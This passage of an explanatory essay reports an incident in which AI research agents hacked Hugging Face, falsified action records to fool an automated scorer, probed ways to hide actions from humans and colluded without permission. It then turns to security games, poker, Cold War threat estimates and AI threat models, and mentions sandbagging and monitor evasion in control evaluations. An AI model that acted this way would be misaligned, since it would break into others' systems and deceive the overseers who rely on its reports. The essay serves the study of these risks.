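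Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents had made little effort to hide it from people. The agents did learn to falsify records of their actions, but they did so to deceive the automated scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests of this technique, which could also have hidden the agents' actions from a human reader. Cotra therefore doubts that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

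### What the warning changed

In response, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in much more of its training and testing. It says that if this monitoring had been running in July, its security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

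This shows that a company can switch off a dangerous model, but it is a fairly easy case. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so stopping it harmed no customers. MIRI's argument is about systems that hospitals or power grids rely on, and OpenAI hasn't had to switch off anything like that.

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

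California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the attorney general as saying it was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. If OpenAI is right, penalizing one company won't solve the problem, though it might persuade the others to spend more on safety.

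In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. A company has reasons to present an embarrassing failure as proof of how capable its models are, and readers who notice this may dismiss the danger along with the publicity. So even a public, well-documented warning can fail to convince many of the people who would have to act on it.

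### The errors nobody notices

The repair in early July shows the risk of correcting only the errors people notice. OpenAI removed the flaw that the agents had used, but not their tendencies to cheat, keep working on impossible tasks and cooperate without permission. Those tendencies probably came from training, so the agents still had the same reasons to look for another flaw.

Repeated corrections of this kind can also make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose an AI has 90 obvious bad habits and 10 subtle ones. In each round of testing, its developers find and remove 80 percent of the remaining obvious habits but only 10 percent of the remaining subtle ones. They find 73 habits in the first round, about 15 in the second and about 4 in the third. About 8 bad habits then remain, 7 of them subtle, though the falling counts make it look as if the developers have almost finished.

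Failed attacks could leave a population of hostile AIs more patient on average, because the rash ones reveal themselves and people remove them. Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

Beyond its first repair, OpenAI intends to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Whether this will work is uncertain, partly because the independent investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has called for investigations that do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to check whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes, which could take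 weeks or months.

A fall in the number of incidents could mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better. Developers can get some idea of which it is by training subtle bad habits into a copy of a model and measuring how much of the resulting misbehaviour their monitors catch. If the monitors catch one case in ten, four real cases of that kind caught in a month suggest about forty occurred. The estimate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to test.

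## What defenders gain and lose by modelling an attacker's mistakes

Defenders are lucky if a hostile AI gives itself away by attacking too early. To exploit an attacker's mistakes deliberately, defenders have to predict them. Researchers have tested whether such predictions help against human volunteers, simulated hackers and poker programs.

### Eight gates and three guards

Many of these tests use a security game. The defender has too few guards to protect every target, so she chooses the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker knows these probabilities, as a terrorist might after watching an airport for weeks, but doesn't know where the guards will be that day. He then picks one target. The two sides can value the same target differently, so the game is usually not zero-sum.

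*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) based its version of the game on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. For each gate, they could see the chance of a guard, the reward if there was no guard and the penalty if there was one. For example, a gate with a 59 percent chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3 has an expected value to the attacker of 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points.

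An optimal attacker always chooses the gate with the highest expected value. In the quantal response model, he is only more likely to choose it. If U_i is the expected value of target i, the probability that he attacks it is

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_k exp(λU_k),

where the sum runs over all the targets. At λ = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows towards infinity he becomes an optimal attacker. Suppose there are two gates, worth 3 points and 1 point to him. At λ = 0.55 he is about three times as likely to choose the better one, and at λ = 5 he almost never chooses the worse one. Small mistakes are therefore common in this model and expensive ones are rare.

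The value of λ depends on the units used for payoffs, so a value estimated in one game can't simply be used in another. If every payoff were ten times as large, someone who made the same choices would have a λ one tenth the size.

Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the choices of 80 people, recruited online, who each played 35 games, and got a best fit of 0.55. They then computed the best defence against an attacker with that λ and tested it on other people, using seven sets of payoffs and at least 80 players per game. The players earned or lost a cent per point and didn't learn their results until the end.

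On average, the defence built for fallible attackers did better than the one built for an optimal attacker in all seven sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. It also did significantly better than the maximin defence in all seven, although maximin generally had the best worst case, as expected.

### Why planning for a perfect attacker wasn't safe

The defence built for an optimal attacker had some of the worst results against individual players. About two thirds of the players' choices differed from its predictions, and it was designed with little allowance for this.

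Yang and colleagues list the guards' odds and the players' choices, which show what went wrong. In their second set of payoffs, the defence designed against an optimal attacker made all eight gates worth about 1 point to him, so he had no reason to prefer any of them. The standard calculation assumes that such an attacker picks the gate that is best for the defender. That was gate 2, where she could expect to gain 5.8 points, but only 10 of the 90 players chose it. Another 31 chose gates 6 and 8, which had no guards, and the defender lost 6 points for each attack on gate 6.

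The defender's results for this set work out roughly as follows:

| Defence | Result it predicts | Average against the players | Result at the worst gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −0.2 or better | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| For an optimal attacker | 5.8 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| For a fallible attacker (λ = 0.55) | 1.7 | 1.4 | −3.5 |

The defence designed for an optimal attacker did no better on average than maximin, and its worst case was far worse. The quantal defence did much better on average, but an attacker who wanted only to hurt the defender could still have made her lose 3.5 points.

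Game theorists assume that an attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour because she can give him a reason to. If she moves a little protection from gate 2 to the other gates, gate 2 becomes slightly more attractive than the rest, and an optimal attacker will choose it. But a fallible attacker hardly notices slight differences. At λ = 0.55, an advantage of a tenth of a point makes him only about 6 percent more likely to choose one gate than another.

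This is consistent with the minimax theorem. In a zero-sum game, the best defence against an optimal attacker is also the maximin defence, which is partly why Yang and colleagues left out a zero-sum set of payoffs. Planning for an optimal attacker becomes risky when a choice that only slightly lowers the attacker's payoff can greatly lower the defender's.

### Predicting mistakes or limiting the damage

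A defender can guard against that risk without predicting anyone's mistakes. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker doesn't make his best choice. With the setting they used, if the attacker gives up one point by choosing a worse gate, the defender's result may fall by at most one point. The defence in the table would break this rule, because an attacker who went to gate 6 instead of gate 2 would give up nothing, while the defender's result would fall by almost 12 points.

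Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal defence on 100 new sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. Each set had only 25 to 42 players, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

The players' choices differed significantly from the quantal model's predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. A poor value of λ might have explained this, so Pita and colleagues took 15 sets that MATCH had won and fitted λ separately to each, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. In a rematch with these values, MATCH still won eight and drew seven. Because the rematch included only sets that MATCH had already won, it doesn't show how a well-fitted quantal defence would do in general. But λ varied so much between games that it would be hard to guess for an attacker nobody has observed.

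A better model of the attacker reversed the result within a year. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people don't calculate expected values. They kept the quantal formula but replaced U with a weighted sum of three numbers that the players could see on the screen:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty, as a negative number).

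By these weights, ten extra percentage points of protection deterred people about as much as a 2.7-point cut in the reward. The weights came from only 33 people playing ten games, but the new model's predictions were consistent with the choices in 51 of the earlier 100 sets, compared with 8 for the original. The defence based on the new model beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 new sets and lost in one.

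The new defence's lead shrank when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and a tuned limit on losses. Against this improved MATCH, the new defence won five sets and lost three. Much of its advantage had come from knowing what people pay attention to, which also helps a defender who only wants to limit the damage.

Online workers playing for cents may be poor stand-ins for terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts chose somewhat better, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77 for the online workers in the same games. Their choices were still far from optimal, and the new defence did better than the one for an optimal attacker in all 22 sets, significantly in 19. Against MATCH, the new defence, using weights from the online workers, won six sets and lost three.

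In a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards, the new defence at first beat MATCH by eight sets to three, then by eleven to one after the researchers refitted the weights to that game. A model of the attacker therefore seems most useful when it is based on similar people in a similar situation. MATCH depends less on this similarity, but the defender must still know how much the attacker values each target.

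### Decoys for hackers

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (August 2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, applied the quantal model to computer networks where a defender can set up decoys that look like real machines. They simulated both the attacker and the defender, so their results show what follows from the model, not how real hackers behave. The networks had 8 or 16 machines with real security flaws, and the payoffs came from two versions of a standard scoring system for such flaws, making four games.

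For each game, the experiments paired six values of λ that the defender might assume with six that the attacker might really have. The quantal defence beat the defence for an optimal attacker in all 144 combinations, even when the defender's guess was wrong by a factor of 100. In one of the 16-machine games, however, it gained only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a total of about −77.

Ties again explain most of the difference. The larger network contained several copies of the same servers, as real networks do. The defence designed for an optimal attacker left five machines equally attractive to him, and its predicted score depended on him choosing one of those that were best for the defender. The simulated attackers spread their attacks evenly over all five, which lowered the defender's score by about half a point. With the other scoring system, nine machines were tied, some of them much more damaging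 to lose, and the defence scored about 17 points worse than predicted.

The quantal defence lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who chose the target they judged best except when they chose completely at random, which one of them did half the time. It won against attackers whose errors in valuing each target followed a bell curve, and against one who chose the most damaging of several options that were nearly equally good for him. A defender who doesn't know λ can also plan for the average over a range of values. In the game with the small gains, this lowered the defender's score by almost nothing against erratic attackers and raised it by about a tenth of a point against the most reliable ones.

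In one of the 8-machine games, the attacker who did the most damage was one who made a moderate number of mistakes. A defender who knew λ and planned for it could expect −51.2 against this attacker (λ = 0.5), compared with −47.3 against an almost random one (λ = 0.1) and −48.9 against a nearly perfect one. This is probably because an almost random attacker wastes many attacks, while a perfect one goes where the defender's odds steer him. The attacker in between is good enough to find valuable machines but too erratic to steer.

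The gains of 46 to 175 percent in the abstract, which sound much more impressive than a fraction of a point, come from a separate test. Rahman and colleagues rebuilt the larger game with 25 combinations of rewards and costs. For each combination, they averaged each defence's result over four attackers, with λ at 0.5, 2, 10 and 50. They calculated the percentage gain by dividing the difference between the two averages by the average for the defence built for an optimal attacker.

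These percentages depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. An improvement from −10 to −5 is a gain of 50 percent, but if every payoff were 90 points higher, the same improvement would take the defender from 80 to 85, a gain of about 6 percent. The rebuilt games also scale their payoffs differently from the main ones. With the standard rewards and costs, the gain in the rebuilt game was at least 77 percent, while in the main game with the small gains it averaged about a quarter of one percent. Rahman and colleagues say the main finding is how consistent the advantage is, not how large.

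### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

Poker researchers have studied what happens when a player relies on an opponent's mistakes and the opponent stops making them. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so a player who plays a maximin strategy can't lose on average, apart from any fee to the house. But that strategy may win very little from a bad opponent.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured both sides of this trade-off in two-player Texas hold 'em. They watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for five million hands, then built a model of its habits and computed a best response to the model. One program, A60, was so weak that the response tailored to it won 2,170 small bets per thousand hands, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750. A program that played close to the maximin strategy won just 93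 from A60.

The tailored programs did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. The six that Johanson and colleagues designed for opponents other than A60 all lost to it. Over the whole tournament, the tailored programs' average results ranged from a loss of 148 to a gain of 3, while the near-maximin program averaged a gain of 56 and lost to none of the seven.

Johanson and colleagues propose trusting the model only partly. Suppose a defender thinks a new version of an opponent's program will play 75 percent of hands like the old one, and has no idea about the rest. She can compute the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability 0.75 and otherwise plays whatever hurts her most. A probability of 0 gives the maximin strategy, and 1 gives the full best response. Johanson and colleagues proved that each strategy in between is the most profitable one for the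 amount of risk it takes. In their poker games, a player who started from the full best response could remove most of the risk by giving up a small part of the profit.

The bargain isn't always so good. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, adapted the method to opponents who follow the quantal model. One of their tests was a version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Both columns are measured from the value of the game:

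| Strategy | Gain against a quantal opponent | Loss against the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Near-maximin | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Trusts the quantal model fully | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Trusts it partly | 2.41 | 3.85 |

Partial trust scored about 1.2 points more than the near-maximin strategy if the model was right, but about 3.7 points less against the best possible opponent, so it was worth using only if the chance of meeting that opponent was below about one in four. Milec and colleagues found a better balance between gains and losses in many smaller games.

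Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, took up a stricter version of the problem, in which the player must still be sure of at least the value of the game, on average, whatever the opponent does. Any departure from the maximin strategy creates some risk, but in a repeated game she can keep this guarantee by risking only what she has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

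Suppose a guard can protect one of three sites each night, and the sites are worth 10, 4 and 1. If she plays maximin, she expects to lose at most 2.86 a night. If the attacker strikes the site worth 1 on the first night, she loses 1.86 less than that. The next night she can guard the site worth 10 for certain, betting that he will strike it. If she is wrong, she loses at most 4, so her total loss is at most 5, less than the 5.71 she could have expected to lose by playing maximin on both nights. When she works out how much she can risk, she must count only the losses she avoided because the attacker chose badly, not those she avoided by luck.

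To give this guarantee, a player has to know the value of the game. In a later paper also called *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out that knowing the value is realistic in small games, but that even the best programs for no-limit Texas hold 'em only approximate the maximin strategy. A government or an AI company can estimate the value of its game far less accurately than a poker program can.

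### Attackers who learn, pretend or strike once

Yang's players could not learn from their results, because they didn't see any until the end. A real attacker who can try repeatedly may improve, so a defence that relies on his present mistakes can become outdated. His improvement always hurts a defender who has departed from maximin in a zero-sum game, but it may help her in other games. In the set of payoffs described earlier, an optimal attacker facing the quantal defence would choose gate 2, and the defender would get about 3 points instead of the 1.4 she averaged against real players. Before relying on an attacker's mistakes, a defender should therefore work out what would happen if he stopped making them.

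An attacker can also make mistakes on purpose to mislead the defender. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much he gives up by doing so. If he strikes the site worth 1 to look foolish, he gives up 1.86 points each time, and a guard who risks only what the attacker has given up can't end up worse off overall. But with only two sites, the maximin guard makes both equally good for the attacker. He can then strike the more valuable one every night for a month without giving up any points, wait until the guard stands there permanently, and strike the other.

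An AI that deliberately fails a test of its abilities may be in a similar position, since it loses little by failing unless its developers respond by retraining or replacing it. Even when it does lose something, tracking those losses may not protect the developers. The poker guarantee works because a player never risks more than she has already gained, whereas what an AI gives up by making mistakes on small tasks is tiny compared with what its developers could lose if they then gave it control of something important.

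If the attacker acts only once, the defender has no record of his mistakes and no earlier gains to risk. She can still use a model based on similar attackers, or plan for a range of values of λ, as in the decoy simulations, which also involved a single attack. MATCH and the maximin defence don't require a record of his behaviour. Averages are a poor guide if one bad result would be irreversible, and the defences with good averages in these experiments did worse than maximin in the worst case.

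The quantal model can still make a defender more careful about a single attack, because it assigns some probability to attacks on targets that an optimal attacker would ignore. Suppose a target is worth 6 points less to the attacker than his best option, but losing it would do the defender 100 times as much damage. At λ = 0.55, he is about 4 percent as likely to attack it as his best option, so it accounts for almost four times as much expected damage as that option. A defender who plans only for an optimal attacker would leave it unguarded.

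## How governments and AI developers choose the adversary to plan for

In the security games, researchers could watch dozens of people attack before designing a defence. Governments and AI companies usually know much less about their opponents, who may also be trying to mislead them. So they often plan for what they think a sensible opponent would do, or for something worse to be safe. Both methods have failed, either by exaggerating a danger or by missing one.

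### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. By December, American intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that it had four at that point.

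| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later finding | 4 |

The agencies knew a fair amount about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the factories were making. The figure of 140 to 200 comes from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which rests partly on a calculation of how many missiles Soviet planners would need. With 400 to 500 ready to launch, the Soviets could almost certainly have done severe damage to American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, but ships, submarines and bombers already in the air could still have retaliated. The Board doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a crash programme that fell short of decisive superiority, so it predicted a smaller force. The Air Force's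 intelligence chief disagreed and expected 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964, but the real number levelled off at 209.

Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their bulky first ICBMs and wait for a better model, which may well have been their best option. The Board was probably right that they were sensible, but it worked out the sensible choice for a country with a better missile because it didn't know how awkward theirs was.

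The estimators also decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile deployment didn't show there was none, according to a 1968 review in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). This was reasonable while they could see so little of the Soviet Union. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a large missile force exists, and a search would find it only 20 percent of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that it exists to 44 percent. If the search would find it 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 percent. Satellite photographs made this more reliable kind of search possible in 1961, and the agencies cut their estimate within months.

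Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that he told his son the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed. It adds that, until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build.

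Secretary of Defense McNamara (1967) defended planning for "a worst plausible case" in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. The United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 missile submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He said 400 weapons would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, while the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Some of that surplus was deliberate, since enough weapons had to survive a surprise attack. But he admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

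American estimators then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. In 1964 they said they didn't expect the Soviet Union to try to match the number of American missiles and bombers, since a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack. From 1968 to 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 missiles and bombers, almost exactly as many as the United States had added in the previous five years. Garthoff finds the mistake hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had built far more than it needed.

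### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, examine the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts. The group's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that its members were chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Their task was to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested, and nobody appointed another team to find out whether there was a good case that they were less threatening.

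Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This is a real danger, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing it. Team B was also right that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet military spending, though the agencies had already begun to correct the estimate.

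But Team B itself pictured the Soviet Union as a country that wanted superiority, could pay for it and seldom had a project go wrong. It predicted perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Team B also found it hard to understand why the Soviet Union had spent so much on research into detecting submarines without sound and not deployed a system that could do it, and suggested that such systems might already be in use, undetected. An analyst who treats both seeing a weapon and not seeing it as signs of danger can never learn that the danger is smaller than expected.

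A separate Team B panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and official estimates became more pessimistic after its report. By the end of the decade, American intelligence thought that half of the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that the real distance was about 350 to 400 metres.

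That difference matters a great deal when the target is a concrete silo. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo only if it lands within 300 metres. If half of all warheads land within a distance c of the target, the standard formula for the chance of a hit is

1 − 0.5^((300/c)²).

At c = 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo and two have an 86 percent chance. At 400 metres, the figures are 32 and 54 percent. If the Soviet Union had fired two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos, about 140 silos would have survived in the first case and 460 in the second. Podvig's own calculation, which uses the actual warheads and silos, suggests that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

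Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped to justify new American missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. Cahn (1993), in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, blames exaggerated threats for a trillion-dollar military build-up in the 1980s that took money from schools, roads and health care. That is probably too much to blame on one report. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, while Podvig thinks it influenced their view of Soviet intentions. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary for most of the build-up, told critics that planners should always use worst-case analysis because being wrong would be too dangerous. He added that America had won the Cold War.

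### Pearl Harbor

In the summer of 1941, the American official Dean Acheson argued that no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster for Japan. The attack did bring disaster, but Japan's leaders chose it because the United States had cut off most of Japan's oil, and they preferred a desperate gamble to giving up their conquests in China. They hoped a few quick victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate.

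American commanders also underestimated how well Japan could carry out the attack. Many officers thought the water in Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, but the Japanese navy fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep. The army commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them. This made them easy targets for bombers. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

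Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shows that American intelligence had collected many signs of an attack, but they were hard to pick out among all the reports pointing elsewhere. A better estimate of Japan's overall skill would not have helped much, because Japan chose its war badly but planned its first battle very well. Planners would have ruled out the war if they had expected a consistently competent enemy, and the torpedo attack if they had expected a consistently foolish one.

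### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. From 1990 it tried to make biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed some of its imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which describes repeated failures. The cult sprayed what it thought was botulinum toxin around Tokyo without harming anyone. One member fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned, but didn't become ill. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody caught the disease, because the cult had used a strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine.

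Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Even that attack was clumsy. The cult expected a police raid, so it made an impure batch in a hurry, and its members released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips.

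Aum's money and scientists would have led an analyst to expect a biological disaster that never came. But an analyst who looked only at its failures with biological weapons might have dismissed the group before the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. Most attempts fail, but a group that survives its failures can keep trying, and may switch to a weapon it finds easier.

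The comparison also shows why AI developers worry about weak attackers. Aum's anthrax failed partly because of a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser could have quickly pointed out. If an AI gave such advice, the cult's record would be a poor guide to its next attempt.

### Between the optimal and the typical

Planners have developed several standards that fall between assuming a perfect opponent and assuming an average one. Military planners often focus on what an opponent could do rather than what it seems to want, because intentions are hidden and can change quickly, while missiles take years to build. McNamara said it was "in a sense" irrelevant whether the Soviet Union wanted to be able to win with a first strike, since the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way. This approach works well for existing weapons but less well for forecasts, because what an opponent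 will be able to do in five years depends on what it decides to build now.

The British government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after setting aside highly unlikely variations. It uses this standard for terrorist attacks as well as floods and epidemics. The standard can fail if planners choose the wrong scenario. Before 2020, the government's worst case for pandemic influenza involved more than 800,000 deaths, while its worst case for other new infectious diseases involved no more than a few hundred. The public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an error that a more pessimistic influenza scenario would not have corrected.

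RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) sets a range of standards instead of one. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The report sorts attackers into five tiers by the effort they can put into one operation:

| Tier | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
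| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Capable state, on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion |

Each tier has a matching security level, which a company reaches when it can probably stop most attackers of that tier. The report suggests measures for each level, from ordinary password rules to isolated networks. It concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would take new research and help from governments.

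The tiers require a company to state which attackers it has given up trying to stop. They measure resources, though, and give little information about how well an attacker uses them. Aum, for example, would have ranked quite high by budget and staff.

### The attackers AI developers assume

Developers assume different attackers for different dangers. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), a model reaches the "high" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches "critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's lower threshold similarly concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one well-supported teams of experts.

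Novices are a good starting point because they far outnumber experts, so helping them adds many more potential attackers. They can also gain more from a model's help, because experts already know much of what it could explain.

A more practical reason is that developers have little chance of stopping experts. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that refusals work moderately well when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. He recommends focusing on the later effects of misuse. For biology, that could mean having synthetic DNA sellers check each order.

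Developers assume stronger attackers when they plan for theft, because one successful theft permanently gives the attacker the whole model. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists and most other hackers, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that target the company with their best methods. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year recommends the second of RAND's security levels for models that could help with weapons, and the fourth for models that could automate AI research, which would be much more attractive targets for states.

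These choices also reflect what companies can defend against. A company that can't stop a determined state has a reason to leave states out of its threat model, whether or not any are trying to get in. A company that publishes this exclusion is at least being honest, but readers shouldn't take it as a finding that state attacks are unlikely.

When the possible attacker is the AI itself, some researchers assume that it will attack. In Redwood Research's control evaluations, people invent ways for a model to get past its monitors, then test whether the monitors catch these attempts. This avoids guessing the model's intentions, but a stronger model might find a method the people missed. Rescorla describes a similar practice for agents in ordinary use. Nobody knows how to make an agent completely reliable once it reads text from strangers, so developers should assume it will misbehave and limit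 the damage it can do.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices, the attackers that developers worry about first. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants tried tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

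About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

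This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. If AI really made each of three necessary steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

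The result also depends on who the attacker is. A group like Aum would have years instead of weeks, money for equipment, and a trained biologist who could tell a useful answer from a bad one. AI might help such a group more than it helps a beginner without basic laboratory skills, or less, if the group already has the knowledge the model would provide. Hong and colleagues didn't test either possibility. The trial also made the work easier for novices by giving them a laboratory and a list of tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain the materials without attracting attention. The models tested were more than a year old by late 2026.

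### Deterring a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming power or risk losing control of the AI. The sabotage would start with spying and hidden interference and escalate, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none should try to gain such power. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think it already exists.

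The argument depends on states judging their chances fairly well. Like an overconfident AI that attacks too early, a state that underestimates the chance of sabotage may go ahead when a better-informed state would hold back, and provoke an attack.

The state doing the sabotage can also be wrong. If it examines 20 large, harmless foreign AI projects a year and has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it has a 33 percent chance of attacking at least one of them that year.

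Critics have focused on these problems. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe one another's progress well enough, so they might miss a breakthrough that needs little computing power or mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that MAIM needs clearer red lines, set early enough for states to act on them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation, partly because a state can rebuild a damaged project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear limits.

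Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They propose that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also say that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires that only "rational actors" have dangerous AI. They give this as one reason to stop chips from being smuggled to terrorists and rogue states.

But keeping chips from terrorists doesn't make the great powers rational. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of their AI because falling behind would seem worse. Leaders who would take that risk might also risk being sabotaged. Inspections and clear warnings are the strongest part of the proposal because they would reduce mistakes however rational the leaders are.

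### What each mistake costs

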